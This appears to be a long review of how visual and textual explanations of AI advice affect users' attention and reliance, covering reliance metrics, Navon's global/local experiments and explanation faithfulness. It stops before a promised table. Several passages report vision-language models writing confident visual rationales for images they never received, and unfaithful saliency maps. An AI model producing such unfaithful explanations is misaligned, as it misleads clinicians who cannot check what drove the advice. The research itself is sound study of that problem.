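# Visual and Textual Explanations of AI Decisions: Effects on Users' Information Processing and Reliance

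## What AI explanations look like and how reliance on AI is measured

Explainable AI research looks for ways to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. It matters most where the AI only gives advice and a person decides, as often happens in medicine, lending and hiring. There, an explanation should help the person follow good advice and reject bad advice. Explanations can use pictures or words, and the choice may affect what people notice, how much they check and what they decide.

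In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with advice from an AI. Each case included an X-ray, some context about the patient and a suggested finding such as "Pneumonia". Depending on the experimental condition, participants also saw a heatmap, a written rationale, both or neither.

A heatmap, a bar chart and a sentence can carry roughly the same information. Suppose a model suggests pneumonia from a chest X-ray, and its output depended mostly on the lower part of the right lung. A heatmap would colour that area red on the X-ray. A bar chart would list the regions of the chest, with a long bar for the right lower lung and short bars for the rest. A sentence would read, "The system suggests pneumonia, mainly because of the right lower lung."

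### How each format is made

The heatmap in this example is a saliency map, an overlay on the input that marks the parts said to have influenced the output most. The simplest way to make one is to cover one patch of the X-ray at a time and rerun the model for each patch. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) explain in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* that a patch was critical if covering it changes the decision a lot.

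Kayser and colleagues used another common method, Grad-CAM, which works from the network's internal values. Their network condenses each X-ray into a 7 by 7 grid, with 1,024 numbers per cell, one for each channel. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the pneumonia score responds to each channel, then uses these values as weights to add up the channels in every cell. Software stretches the 49 results over the full image and colours them, which is why such heatmaps look like soft blobs. Each cell covers a seventh of the image's width, so the map cannot trace the edge of a small lesion.

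A bar chart usually starts from a feature attribution, a score for each input feature that states how much it pushed the output one way or the other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey of these methods, gives a common requirement for the scores, completeness:

Σ φᵢ ≈ f(x) − f(x′)

Here φᵢ is the score of feature i, f(x) is the model's output for this case and f(x′) is its output for a reference case, such as a blank or average image. Say the pneumonia score is 0.20 for the reference and 0.80 for the patient. The feature scores must then add up to 0.60, for instance +0.45 for the right lower lung, +0.10 for the right upper lung, +0.10 for the left lung and −0.05 for the area around the heart. LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods for finding such scores. LIME fits a simple model to many slightly altered copies of the case, while SHAP averages how much each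 feature adds to the output when it is combined with different sets of the other features.

A program can present those four numbers in any of the formats by shading the regions, drawing the bars or inserting the largest score into a template sentence. The template sentence adds no information to the attribution.

In the chest X-ray study, a language model received the image features and the label that the classifier had already predicted, and wrote a rationale for that label. It had learned to do this from sentences in real radiology reports, which mention the location, size and severity of a finding and how sure the radiologist was. Such a rationale can therefore hedge or sound certain, and it can name a medical sign, neither of which a heatmap can do. An experiment that compares a heatmap with a free-text rationale thus changes the content as well as the format, so it cannot isolate the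 effect of format. Only a comparison built from one set of scores, such as bars against a template sentence, keeps the content constant.

### Explanations can misreport the model

Any of these formats can misrepresent what drove the output. An explanation that represents it accurately is called faithful. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, a saliency map should ideally mark every region that substantially influenced the output and no others. Some methods fall well short of this ideal. The paper describes earlier checks in which certain maps could be insensitive to the model's parameters, and other checks in which several attribution methods ranked features little better than chance.

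The usual test of an explanation's faithfulness removes the features with the highest scores and measures how far the model's output drops. A companion test keeps only those features and checks whether the output stays roughly the same. The tests do not always agree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines cases in which two accepted tests prefer opposite explanations of the same output. Calling a method "faithful" therefore means little unless the reader knows which test was used.

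*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) compared Grad-CAM with radiologists on 520 chest X-ray findings. For the better of two models, the hottest point of the map fell inside the true location of the finding 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists. A miss does not prove that the map was unfaithful, since the model may have used something outside the lesion. Both models' maps also passed a basic check, changing completely when the researchers scrambled the models' final layers.

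Chapagai and colleagues asked whether findings were correct more often when the heatmap concentrated on the chest. At the hospital that supplied the training data, concentration on the chest predicted correctness no better than chance for one model (0.484, where 0.5 is chance) and barely better for the other (0.524). It was clearly informative only for one model at one outside site. Concentration on the chest is a crude measure, and a radiologist might see more in a heatmap. Still, a sensible-looking heatmap seems to be weak evidence that the advice beside it is right.

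Written rationales can be more plainly wrong, citing visual evidence that the model never received. In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) gave four models 60 image-based questions from an Italian medical exam, then repeated them with a blank placeholder instead of the image. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell only from 88.0% to 79.5%, and Gemini 2.0's from 83.7% to 81.3%. GPT-4o's fell from 83.2% to 55.3%, largely because it refused to answer. Without the images, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 still described visual details. On one chest X-ray question, GPT-5-mini correctly identified the round shadows as ECG electrodes and cited their regular spacing. Those details cannot have produced the answers, because the models had no image to take them from. The question set was small, newer models have since replaced those tested, and the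 experiment doesn't show how often rationales are false when the image is present. But models in general can write a fluent reason for an answer they reached in some other way.

The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that drafts radiology reports, acknowledges that such systems tend to produce fluent text without showing what it is based on. The report also presents maps that link each answer to regions of the image, and describes them as early and exploratory.

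Faithfulness is also separate from medical correctness. A rationale that points to a real shadow in the right lower lung is correct, yet it is unfaithful if the model based its answer on a marker that the hospital stamps on its films. Kayser and colleagues had three radiologists rate each explanation's correctness from 1 to 7. A doctor using the system can also judge correctness, at least partly, but can't tell from the screen whether the explanation is faithful.

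### Two meanings of "global" and "local"

Two literatures use the words "global" and "local" for unrelated things, which causes a good deal of confusion. In explainable AI, the words describe an explanation's scope. A "global explanation" covers how the model works in general, for instance which signs it weighs most heavily across all patients. A "local explanation" covers one output, such as the pneumonia suggestion for this patient. Plainer names are whole-model explanation and single-case explanation.

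In psychology, "global" and "local" describe how a person processes information: global processing starts from the overall pattern, local processing from the parts. The type of explanation and the type of processing can differ. A heatmap of one X-ray is a local explanation because it covers a single case, but a doctor may process it globally, seeing one overall pattern at a glance. Readers may also work through a long written explanation of the whole model detail by detail, which is local processing of a global explanation.

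*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 articles, describes a classification that separates an explanation's scope from its presentation format, which may be visual, verbal or analytic (numbers and data charts). Because "local" refers to scope, a finding that "local explanations" helped users does not show whether pictures or text work better, or whether users paid attention to detail.

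### The standard experiment

Most experiments on reliance use a two-step design from older research on how people take advice from other people. The participant first decides alone, then sees the AI's advice, with or without an explanation, and decides again. Researchers compare the two answers.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each of 16 reviews, participants gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw the AI's verdict, and could then change their answer and rating. Half the participants saw only the verdict. The other half also saw a visual explanation, computed with LIME, that highlighted the words in the review that most influenced the AI's verdict. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose eight reviews it classified correctly and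 eight it classified incorrectly, which gave participants enough wrong advice to react to.

In the one-step variant, participants see the case, the advice and the explanation together and give a single answer. Kayser and colleagues used this variant. Each participant read 80 X-rays, 20 per condition, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and said whether the suggested finding was definitely, maybe or not present.

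The first answer in a two-step study shows what the person would have done without the AI, which a one-step study can only estimate from averages. But people may anchor on that first answer, and they may treat the advice differently because they have already worked through the case. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that anchoring reduced switching in their own data. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prefer the one-step design partly to avoid these effects, and partly because people in many workplaces never have to make an independent decision first.

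Two-step studies are nevertheless the most common. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments with behavioural measures of calibrated reliance. Reliance is calibrated when people follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Twenty of the experiments used two or more steps and four used one, with some using both. Twenty tested laypeople or online workers, and seven only simulated the AI. The chest X-ray trial is therefore unusual in combining medically trained participants with a working model.

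### Counting the errors

Reliance means following the AI's advice in one's decision. It can fail in two directions. Over-reliance is following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. In a two-step study with right and wrong answers, the first answer, the advice and the final answer combine in eight ways. Schemmer and colleagues drop the four in which the person and the AI agree from the start, because nobody can tell there whether the person followed the AI or simply kept their own view. The other four look like this:

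| First answer | AI advice | Person switches to the AI's answer | Person keeps first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correct AI reliance | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

Each row gives one ratio:

Relative AI reliance = cases in which the person was first wrong, the AI was right and the person switched ÷ all cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI was right

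Relative self-reliance = cases in which the person was first right, the AI was wrong and the person held firm ÷ all cases in which the person was first right and the AI was wrong

Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on both.

One number is not enough to measure reliance on AI. Suppose doctors and an AI read the same 100 X-rays, each with two possible answers. Doctors alone get 60 right and the AI gets 70 right. One group of doctors sees the AI's explanations in format A and another in format B, and nobody changes an answer that the AI agrees with.

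| Starting point | Cases | Right at the end, format A | Right at the end, format B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor and AI both right | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Doctor and AI both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Doctor wrong, AI right | 30 | 24 | 12 |
| Doctor right, AI wrong | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 68 | 68 |

Accuracy is 68% with either format. With format A, relative AI reliance is 80% (24/30) and relative self-reliance is 20% (4/20). With format B, they are 40% and 80%. Doctors who see format A give up sixteen correct readings because of bad advice, while those who see format B give up four but ignore good advice eighteen times. A hospital that cared mainly about errors introduced by the AI would choose B. Both groups are less accurate than the AI alone, which gets 70%.

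The example also shows how much the over-reliance rate depends on its definition. A one-step study doesn't record the doctor's first answer, so it has to count every wrong suggestion the doctor accepts, including the ten shared mistakes. Counted this way, the doctor over-relies in 26 of the 30 cases with wrong advice under format A, and the rate for format B rises from 4 in 20 to 14 in 30. Over-reliance rates from studies with different designs therefore shouldn't be compared directly.

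Schoeffer and colleagues use a one-step model to make a related point, that people can reach the same accuracy with very different patterns of reliance. Suppose an AI is right in 70 of 100 cases. With one explanation, people follow it only 30 times, always correctly, and overrule all 30 of its errors along with 40 pieces of good advice. With another, they follow it 90 times, including all 30 errors, and overrule only good advice. Both groups score 60%. The model also implies that accuracy can rise without any improvement in judgement. If people choose at random when to follow this AI, their expected accuracy is 50% when they follow it in half the cases and 66% when they follow it in 90%. An explanation format that only persuades people to follow the AI more often will therefore look helpful when the AI is usually right.

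Experiments have found that explanations can raise one ratio while lowering the other. *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, an image classification experiment with 126 people, found that explanations shown with confidence scores raised relative self-reliance and lowered relative AI reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found the reverse for explanations that included example cases. People shown examples accepted correct advice more often than those shown only feature-based explanations, and rejected wrong advice less often than those shown no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised overall calibrated reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but there was no sign that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. People overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the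 time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Why trust ratings cannot replace behaviour

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior, so asking people how far they trust the AI, though much easier than observing what they do, does not directly measure reliance. Someone may distrust a bank adviser and still take the advice because it seems the best option available, or trust an adviser in general and reject one recommendation. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect whether trust leads to reliance.

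Raees and Papangelis point out that a person can trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, without ever having assessed its advice. A questionnaire will record high trust whether or not the person can spot an error. Their review concludes that subjective ratings measure perceptions and do not show whether reliance is appropriate.

In the hotel review experiment, measuring only trust would have missed a possible effect of the explanations. Average trust was about the same without highlighted words (4.45 out of 7) as with them (4.40), but relative AI reliance rose from 29.59% to 38.87% with highlighting. This rise should be interpreted cautiously because it was only just statistically significant and participants were barely better than chance at the task.

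In that study, participants who trusted the AI more had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, meaning they followed more of its advice, both correct and incorrect. A rise in trust therefore can't show whether an explanation format has helped people use the AI better or only made them more likely to follow it.

Asking people how much they rely on an AI, rather than how much they trust it, gives a somewhat better measure of reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance correlated with how often they followed the AI's recommendations (r = .425), but explained only about 18% of the variation. The ratings explained about 7% of the variation in how often people used the AI's explanations in their decisions.

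## Global and local processing, and what they predict about pictures and text

Visual and textual explanations could lead to different decisions by changing what people notice. A doctor who takes in a whole X-ray at a glance will catch different mistakes from one who studies a single shadow. Psychologists have compared these two ways of looking since the 1970s, mostly with figures made of letters.

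### Navon's letters

In *Forest Before Trees*, Navon (1977) argued that people register the overall structure of a scene before its details. In an earlier test, he briefly showed people a clock with Greek letters for the hours and arms in sleeves for hands. Everyone recognised the clock, but their recognition of the details was below chance.

That test isn't decisive, because a clock is more familiar than its odd details and people may have guessed the whole from a few parts. Navon therefore needed figures whose whole and parts were equally easy to recognise, and in which neither could be guessed from the other. He drew a large H or S out of many small Hs or Ss. The large letter is the global level and the small letters are the local level. Both levels show the same letter in a consistent figure and different letters in a conflicting one, such as a large H made of small Ss. In a neutral figure,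 the level that the viewer should ignore shows a rectangle.

Navon asked 14 students to identify either the large letter or the small ones by pressing a key. Each figure appeared for 40 milliseconds in one of four places on the screen, and then a block of dots covered it. The average times for correct answers, in milliseconds, were:

| Task | Neutral figure | Consistent figure | Conflicting figure |
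|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the large letter | 462 | 471 | 477 |
| Identify the small letters | 573 | 581 | 664 |

The faster response to the large letter is called global precedence. The other effect, global interference, is a one-way slowing: a conflicting large letter delays people who are trying to identify the small letters, while conflicting small letters barely affect those identifying the large one. Brewster (2025), in *Parsing Arrow Automaticity*, an undergraduate thesis, gives a formula for each:

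Global precedence = local neutral time − global neutral time

Global interference = (local conflicting time − local consistent time) − (global conflicting time − global consistent time)

In Navon's averages, precedence is 573 − 462 = 111 ms, and interference is (664 − 581) − (477 − 471) = 77 ms. All 14 students identified the small letters more slowly in conflicting figures than in consistent ones, but only eight identified the large letter more slowly, about as many as expected by chance.

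Navon tested whether people miss the small letters in a figure because small letters are harder to see. Students heard the name of a letter and pressed a key for it while a figure flashed on the screen. They responded more slowly when the large letter conflicted with the one they heard, but not when the small letters did. A letter of the same small size did slow them when it appeared alone, so its size can't have been the reason they missed it inside the figure. Only three of the students noticed that the figures contained small letters.

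In these experiments, people were either allowed or required to ignore the local level. Navon's last experiment made both levels equally important by asking 16 students whether two briefly shown patterns were identical. When the patterns appeared one after the other, students noticed 88% of the global differences and 72% of the local ones. When the patterns appeared together, they noticed 80% and 54%.

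### What weakens or reverses the effect

Navon's figures were small and shown briefly, and in the main experiment they appeared in unpredictable places. Doctors read X-rays under nearly opposite conditions. In *The perception of hierarchical structure*, a review of this research, Kimchi (2015) lists many conditions that weaken or reverse global precedence, including longer viewing, a figure in the centre of view, a predictable location, and parts that are more meaningful than the whole. The effect is also unlikely once a figure spans more than about 7 to 10 degrees of the visual field. An X-ray 30 cm wide, viewed from 60 cm, spans about 28 degrees.

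Brewster's own experiment had some of these features. The figures, large arrows made of small arrows and large C-shapes made of small Cs, appeared in the centre of the screen for up to two seconds. The 28 students still responded faster to the global level, by 34.5 ms for arrows and 56.3 ms for C-shapes. But the interference scores were only 4.9 and 2.5 ms, neither distinguishable from zero. Conflict between the levels did slow the students, but by about the same amount whichever level they were judging. The sample was small, but the results suggest that the speed advantage of the global level persists under relaxed viewing more than the one-way interference does.

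The number and size of a pattern's elements also affect whether people register the overall shape or the elements first. Kimchi describes an experiment in which people saw a pattern for between 40 and 690 ms and then judged whether two test figures were the same. People make this judgement faster when the test figures resemble what they have just registered, so their speed showed whether they had registered the overall shape or the elements. When the pattern had many small elements, they registered the overall shape first and the elements only after longer exposures. The order was reversed for patterns with a few large elements.

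A conspicuous part can have a similar effect. In an experiment by Han and Humphreys that Kimchi cites, people divided their attention between the global and local levels. A conspicuous local element made them faster at finding local targets and slower at finding global ones.

Mental load also makes people less likely to match patterns by overall shape, at least when they can look for as long as they like. In a pair of experiments, participants chose which of two patterns looked more like a third while remembering either one digit or six. When the patterns appeared for a fraction of a second, load made no difference, and participants matched by overall shape 63% of the time with one digit and 64% with six. With unlimited viewing, the figures were 62% and 41%. People seem to perceive the whole without effort but need some spare mental capacity to keep their attention on it.

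People also differ in how strongly they favour the global or local level. East Asian participants have shown a stronger global preference than white participants. The Himba, a people of northern Namibia, favoured the local level, although they could process both. *Zooming into creativity*, a study of individual differences, adds age, mood and alertness as influences, and notes that a person's bias appears stable over time. Researchers who give different explanation formats to different people could therefore mistake a difference between the groups for an effect of format, unless the groups are large or they measure each person's bias first.

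### Does a way of looking carry over to the next task?

If an explanation can make people look at a case globally or locally, they might look at later cases the same way. A doctor who has just studied ten heatmaps might approach the next X-ray as if it had one too. Some psychologists have made the much broader claim that a processing mode carries over to later, unrelated tasks.

The claim grew out of research on eyewitnesses. Describing a face in words can make people worse at recognising it later, an effect known as verbal overshadowing. A possible reason is that features such as a beard or eye colour are easier to put into words than the arrangement of a face. Describing the face would then push people toward local processing, whereas recognising faces depends on global processing.

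Macrae and Lewis (2002), in *Do I Know You?*, tested whether naming letters alone could produce the same harm. People watched a 30-second video of a staged robbery, then spent ten minutes either naming the large letters in Navon figures, naming the small letters, or reading a novel aloud. They then tried to pick out the robber from eight faces. Lawson (2007) reports in *Local and global processing biases fail to influence face, object, and word* that 83% of the large-letter group chose correctly, compared with 60% of the novel readers and 30% of the small-letter group. In a 2003 replication by Perfect, people did both letter tasks for five minutes each. Accuracy was 80% when the large letters came last and 43% when the small letters did.

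These effects are very large for a few minutes of reading letters. Lawson then ran three studies with faces, objects and words, and found no carry-over. In the first, 60 students memorised photographs of faces and buildings along with written names, and did a short letter task before each memory test to keep the supposed processing mode active. Reading large letters should have helped with faces, and reading small letters with words, but neither did. Lawson's participants made many memory judgements instead of choosing one face from a line-up, so the original effect may still be real for line-ups, but it does not appear to be general.

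Even where the effect occurs, it may have little to do with a processing mode. Hills and Lewis (2009), in *A Spatial Frequency Account*, propose that it is a visual after-effect of staring at small letters. In two of their experiments, people recognised blurred faces better after local letter reading than after global letter reading. Blurring removes fine detail, so a local processing mode should have made the faces harder to recognise.

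Förster and Dannenberg proposed the most ambitious version of the claim in their theory, *GLOMOsys* (2010), which describes one system that processes information globally and another that processes it locally. Using either system to look at something is supposed to make people use the same system when they think, so global looking should help creative thought and local looking should help step-by-step analysis. A later restatement, *GLOMO sys*, adds that global processing helps people grasp the general meaning of new events, while local processing helps them take in details when a situation is familiar or a new event is threatening. If the theory were right, the format of an explanation could influence how people reason about a case as well as where they look.

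Part of the evidence for the theory has since been discredited. The Netherlands Board on Research Integrity found data manipulation in a 2012 paper by Förster and Markus Denzler that tested these predictions, and the journal retracted it. By 2016 Förster had three retractions, according to Retraction Watch's *Journals flag two papers by psychologist Jens Förster* (2016). Förster denied the manipulation claims and said that Denzler had not done the main work on the study, according to Retraction Watch's *Social psychologist forster denies misconduct calls charge terrible misjudgment* (2014).

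Independent tests are a better guide to whether the theory is true, and they have given it little support. In *Does Global and Local Vision Have an Impact on Creative and Analytic Thought?*, Klauer and Singmann (2015) gave 74 people a Navon letter task and then 36 problems in conditional logic. Under the theory, the small-letter group should have done best, but it scored 68%, against 69% for a control group and 70% for the large-letter group. A second study, with 150 people, closely followed an experiment from the retracted paper and used materials supplied by Förster. The groups did not differ reliably on logic problems or in the creativity of the titles they invented for a cartoon.

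De Luca, Verschoor and Hommel (2022), in *The Transfer of Global and Local Processing Modes*, tested for carry-over under conditions meant to favor it. Their participants alternated between two tasks from one trial to the next, so a processing mode had almost no time to fade. Carry-over appeared when the second task was another Navon task. In one experiment, people were 50 ms faster at the global level than at the local level after a global trial, but only 33 ms faster after a local one. The researchers found no carry-over when the second task was to judge the direction of an arrow among distracting arrows, or to spot two numbers in a rapid stream of letters. They concluded that general processing modes either don't exist or don't normally transfer to unrelated tasks.

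A heatmap is therefore unlikely to put a doctor in a "global mode" or a "local mode" that lasts into other work. Carry-over from one X-ray to the next is more plausible, because the two tasks are nearly identical, but a shift of 17 ms would hardly matter in a judgement that takes many seconds. Any useful effect of format has to occur while the person is looking at the case being explained.

### Two opposite predictions

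Navon's results suggest a *picture-global* prediction for AI explanations, that pictures encourage global processing and text encourages local processing. People see a whole picture at once, so they can take in its overall form before any part of it. They read text in sequence and have to assemble the whole from the pieces. Verbal overshadowing seems to fit this prediction, since putting a face into words may draw attention to its separate features. However, participants in that research described the faces themselves, and reading someone else's description may work differently.

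The opposite prediction, *picture-local*, is just as easy to derive. A heatmap with one red patch directs the eye to one place, much like the conspicuous element in Han and Humphreys's experiment. A sentence such as "Both lungs are hazy and the heart is enlarged, which suggests heart failure" can state the gist of the whole image, including a relationship between findings that no single patch of colour expresses.

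The two predictions are partly about different things, because people can process both an explanation and the case it explains either globally or locally. A doctor may process a heatmap globally, as one red area at the lower left of the image, and then process the X-ray locally by examining only that area. How the doctor processes the case matters more for reliance, because the case is where the doctor can find evidence that the advice is wrong.

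The usual heatmap seems more likely to encourage local rather than global processing. Its blobs are few and large, and people in Kimchi's experiment registered such elements before the overall shape. The image is also big and people study it for a long time, both of which weaken global precedence. If checking the explanation takes effort, the added mental load could make it even harder to process the image as a whole. But a heatmap that shades both lungs evenly has no single spot to attract attention, so it might well encourage global processing.

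Whether a text explanation encourages global or local processing probably depends on its wording. A template sentence that names only the highest-scoring region describes one part of the image, however quickly people read it. A free-text rationale can describe the whole image, list details or do both. A bar chart allows either kind of processing, because readers can look at the overall pattern of the bars or go straight to the longest one.

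Timing limits both predictions. People form a first impression of a scene in a fraction of a second, before they could read a sentence or make much sense of a heatmap, so an explanation's format is more likely to affect what they check afterwards than what they see first. Format is even less likely to change how people view the scene in two-step experiments, because the explanation comes after their first answer.

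These predictions are all inferences from experiments on letters, shapes and faces. Eye-tracking can show where people look when they receive an AI explanation, but someone looking at one spot may still be judging the whole image.

### What the predictions imply for reliance

Neither prediction implies that pictures or text are better in general. The effect on over-reliance should depend on where the AI's error is visible.

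Suppose an AI suggests pneumonia because of a hazy area in the right lower lung. In one patient, the haze is real, but it is equally present in both lungs and the heart is enlarged, so heart failure is more likely. The error is visible in the overall pattern, so a doctor who examines only the right lower lung may miss it. In another patient, the suspicious shadow is an ECG electrode, recognizable by its perfectly round edge. A doctor who judges the X-ray by its general appearance may miss this detail and accept the advice.

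| Prediction | AI error shows in the overall pattern | AI error shows in a detail |
|---|---|---|
| Picture-global | Less over-reliance with pictures | Less over-reliance with text |
| Picture-local | Less over-reliance with text | Less over-reliance with pictures |

The same reasoning applies to under-reliance. When the AI is right, people should accept its advice more readily if the format leads them to the level where the supporting evidence is. For example, a rash that covers the whole body is easier to confirm by looking at the whole, while a hairline fracture is easier to confirm by looking closely.

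The right-hand column of the table needs a qualification, because looking locally helps only if the person looks at the right part. A heatmap that highlights the electrode may expose the error, but one that highlights the tissue beside it may hide the error by keeping the doctor's attention there. Grad-CAM heatmaps are too coarse to outline a small object, so the doctor would still have to find the edge that reveals the error within the coloured area.

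### A test that could separate them

An experiment could distinguish the predictions by including both kinds of error, matched so that people without AI advice find them equally hard to spot. Participants would see each case together with wrong advice and either a picture or a sentence, both generated from the same scores. The researchers would then record how often people reject the advice. The result could be calculated in the same way as Navon's interference effect, as a difference between two differences:

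D = (picture − text, for pattern errors) − (picture − text, for detail errors)

If people with pictures reject 70% of the pattern errors and 50% of the detail errors, while people with text reject 55% and 65%, then D is (70 − 55) − (50 − 65) = 30 percentage points. A clearly positive value supports picture-global, and a clearly negative one supports picture-local. In this example, people reject 60% of the wrong advice with either format, so an experiment that pooled the two kinds of error would show no effect of format.

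If D is near zero but people reject more wrong advice of both kinds with one format than with the other, the cause is probably something other than global or local processing. That format may be less persuasive or easier to check. It may also suit the task better for other reasons, a match known as cognitive fit.

Even a large D would not prove that global or local processing caused the difference, so the experiment should measure processing directly. After some cases, the image could disappear and participants could answer one question about the whole image ("Were both lungs hazy?") and one about a part ("Did the shadow have a sharp edge?"). If the picture-global hypothesis is right, participants given picture explanations should do better on the question about the whole, and those given text explanations should do better on the question about the part. The picture-local hypothesis predicts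 the reverse.

The researchers should also vary what the explanations are about, independently of their format. Some participants would see both lungs shaded or read that both lungs are hazy. Others would see a single patch shaded or read about that patch alone. If people given the whole-lung versions catch the same errors whether they saw a picture or read a sentence, then the content of an explanation, rather than its format, directs their attention, and the choice between pictures and text matters much less.

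## Whether the format of an explanation changes what users attend to

No published experiment appears to have given people the same AI explanation as either a picture or text and measured whether they processed the case globally or locally. The picture-global and picture-local predictions are therefore untested for AI explanations, and the existing evidence is indirect. Some experiments varied the format but recorded only how long people took or what they decided, while others tracked people's eyes but varied something other than the format.

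Two recent studies are only partly relevant to this question. *Not All Visual Explanations Work Alike* (Kölmel and Deml, 2026) compares "focal" and "global" explanations for visual inspection. Both kinds are pictures, so the comparison can't show how pictures differ from text. *Construal Level Theory in Explainable AI* (2026), a conference paper that Ruhr-Universität Bochum lists among Daniel Eisenhardt's publications, examines explanation formats, but the outcomes in its title are reliance and performance, which concern what people decide rather than how they process the information.

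Another online experiment, with 293 people, compared written explanations with data graphics for a weather app and a sleep tracker. People who received the written version rated their understanding of the app higher and also scored higher on an objective measure of it. They could have reached that understanding by reading the details closely or by grasping the general idea, so the result doesn't support one prediction over the other.

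### Abstract and concrete thinking

According to construal-level theory, which the Bochum paper applies to AI explanations, people think about distant things abstractly and near things concretely. Someone planning a trip for next year might think about what kind of holiday they want, while someone leaving tomorrow wants to know opening hours and prices. Abstract thinking is similar to global processing but not the same, since a doctor can take in the overall pattern of an X-ray without thinking about it abstractly.

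In *Fit Matters*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research suggesting that text tends to encourage abstract, categorical thinking, while images bring out concrete, perceptual details. This would fit the picture-local prediction better than the picture-global one. They add that the division is far from clear-cut, because a text can list small details and an image can be a simple diagram.

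In one experiment, 464 people used an AI search system to plan trips that were near or far in time or space. The system's answers were abstract or concrete, and came as text alone or with images. People were more confident in their decisions, and found the information more useful and credible, when the system gave concrete answers about near trips and abstract answers about far ones. Adding images improved the concrete answers but not the abstract ones.

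That last result is consistent with the idea that images encourage concrete thinking, but a simpler explanation is that a photograph of a hotel adds information to a detailed description of it, whereas an image as general as an abstract summary may add very little. The experiment measured people's impressions and mental load, not their attention, and the answers were travel information rather than explanations of an AI's decision.

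A recent test also found little support for the central claim of construal-level theory, that distance makes people think more abstractly. *Fit Matters* relies on this claim. *Effects of psychological distance on mental abstraction* (2026), a replication across many laboratories, tested it for four kinds of distance and reported effects as d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. For distance in time, the original study found an effect of 0.92, but the replication's 95% confidence interval ran from 0.003 to 0.16. For distance in space, the effect fell from 0.55 to 0.04. Making an event less likely had almost no effect (0.03). Social distance seemed to make people think *less* abstractly (−0.27), but this effect vanished once the researchers allowed for the response options differing in how positive they were as well as in how abstract.

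The replication didn't test whether images make people think concretely, so that idea could still be right. But the theory is now a weak basis for choosing an explanation format.

### The same information as highlighting, a chart or text

The most useful comparison of formats comes from *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025). People recruited online predicted whether university students in Portugal would finish their degrees or drop out. They saw a table of data about each student, including grades, family background and debts. Each participant judged 15 students in the usual two-step design, and the AI was right about 11 of them.

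The analysis covers 283 people. 72 saw only the AI's suggestion, and the others also saw how important each item of data was to that suggestion. Of those others, 74 saw items in the table shaded red or green, 63 saw a bar chart, and 74 read a written description. The researchers recorded how long people took and what they chose, but not where they looked.

Compared with people who saw no explanation, people took about 1.9 times as long over their final answer with highlighting, 3.2 times as long with the bar chart and 4.0 times as long with the text. Spillner and colleagues think much of this difference is reading time. Reading a paragraph takes longer than glancing at shading on a table one has just studied. The extra time with text doesn't show that people considered the student's record more closely, let alone whether they considered it as a whole or item by item.

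People spent 54% as long on their final answer when the AI's suggestion matched their first answer as when it didn't. In almost 45% of all cases, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

The researchers also hid an attention test in one explanation in the round that used charts and text: an instruction to choose the wrong answer, against the AI's suggestion. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% failed this test. A few may have read the instruction and ignored it, but most probably never noticed it. The test accompanied the easiest case, and all the participants who saw it had already given the same answer as the AI. The result therefore shows how little people read an explanation when they have no reason to doubt the advice. They may read more carefully when they disagree with the AI.

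Final answers that took less than two seconds were correct 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% of those that took more than 20 seconds, so fast answers weren't necessarily careless. People probably took longer over the cases they found hard. Across all cases, accuracy rose from 65.5% before the AI's suggestion to 72.3% after it, about the same as the AI's accuracy alone.

When the AI disagreed with their first answer, participants switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. The odds of switching, meaning the probability of switching divided by the probability of not switching, were 4.9 times as high with a bar chart as with no explanation, and 6.5 times as high with text. At these ratios, someone with a 30% chance of switching without an explanation would have a 68% chance with a bar chart and a 74% chance with text. Highlighting raised the odds by a factor of about 1.5, which could easily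 be due to chance.

These estimates are very imprecise (95% confidence intervals of 1.2 to 20.7 for the chart and 2.0 to 21.7 for the text), so there is no good evidence that text persuaded people more than the chart did.

The statistical analysis doesn't really support the idea that charts and text changed people's minds because people spent longer on them. The analysis controlled for the time people spent on their final answer, which had no clear effect on switching, and the chart and text still had effects. Something else about these formats may have persuaded people, such as the impression that the AI had a proper argument. The longer people had taken on their first answer, the less likely they were to give it up, which fits the worry that two-step experiments anchor people to their first answers.

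The comparison also has a serious flaw, because the data came from two rounds that used different AIs. In the first round, which covered highlighting and no explanation, the researchers scripted the AI's suggestions and calculated the importance scores afterwards. The second round, which covered the chart and the text, used a working model and SHAP scores. People in the second round may have switched more often partly because the AI was different. Only the comparison between chart and text is free of this problem. People took about a quarter longer with the text than with the chart. Any difference in switching between the two is too uncertain to interpret.

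The text increased the odds 6.5-fold for people without prior AI experience, but only about 1.8-fold for people with it. The next table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer after it disagreed with them.

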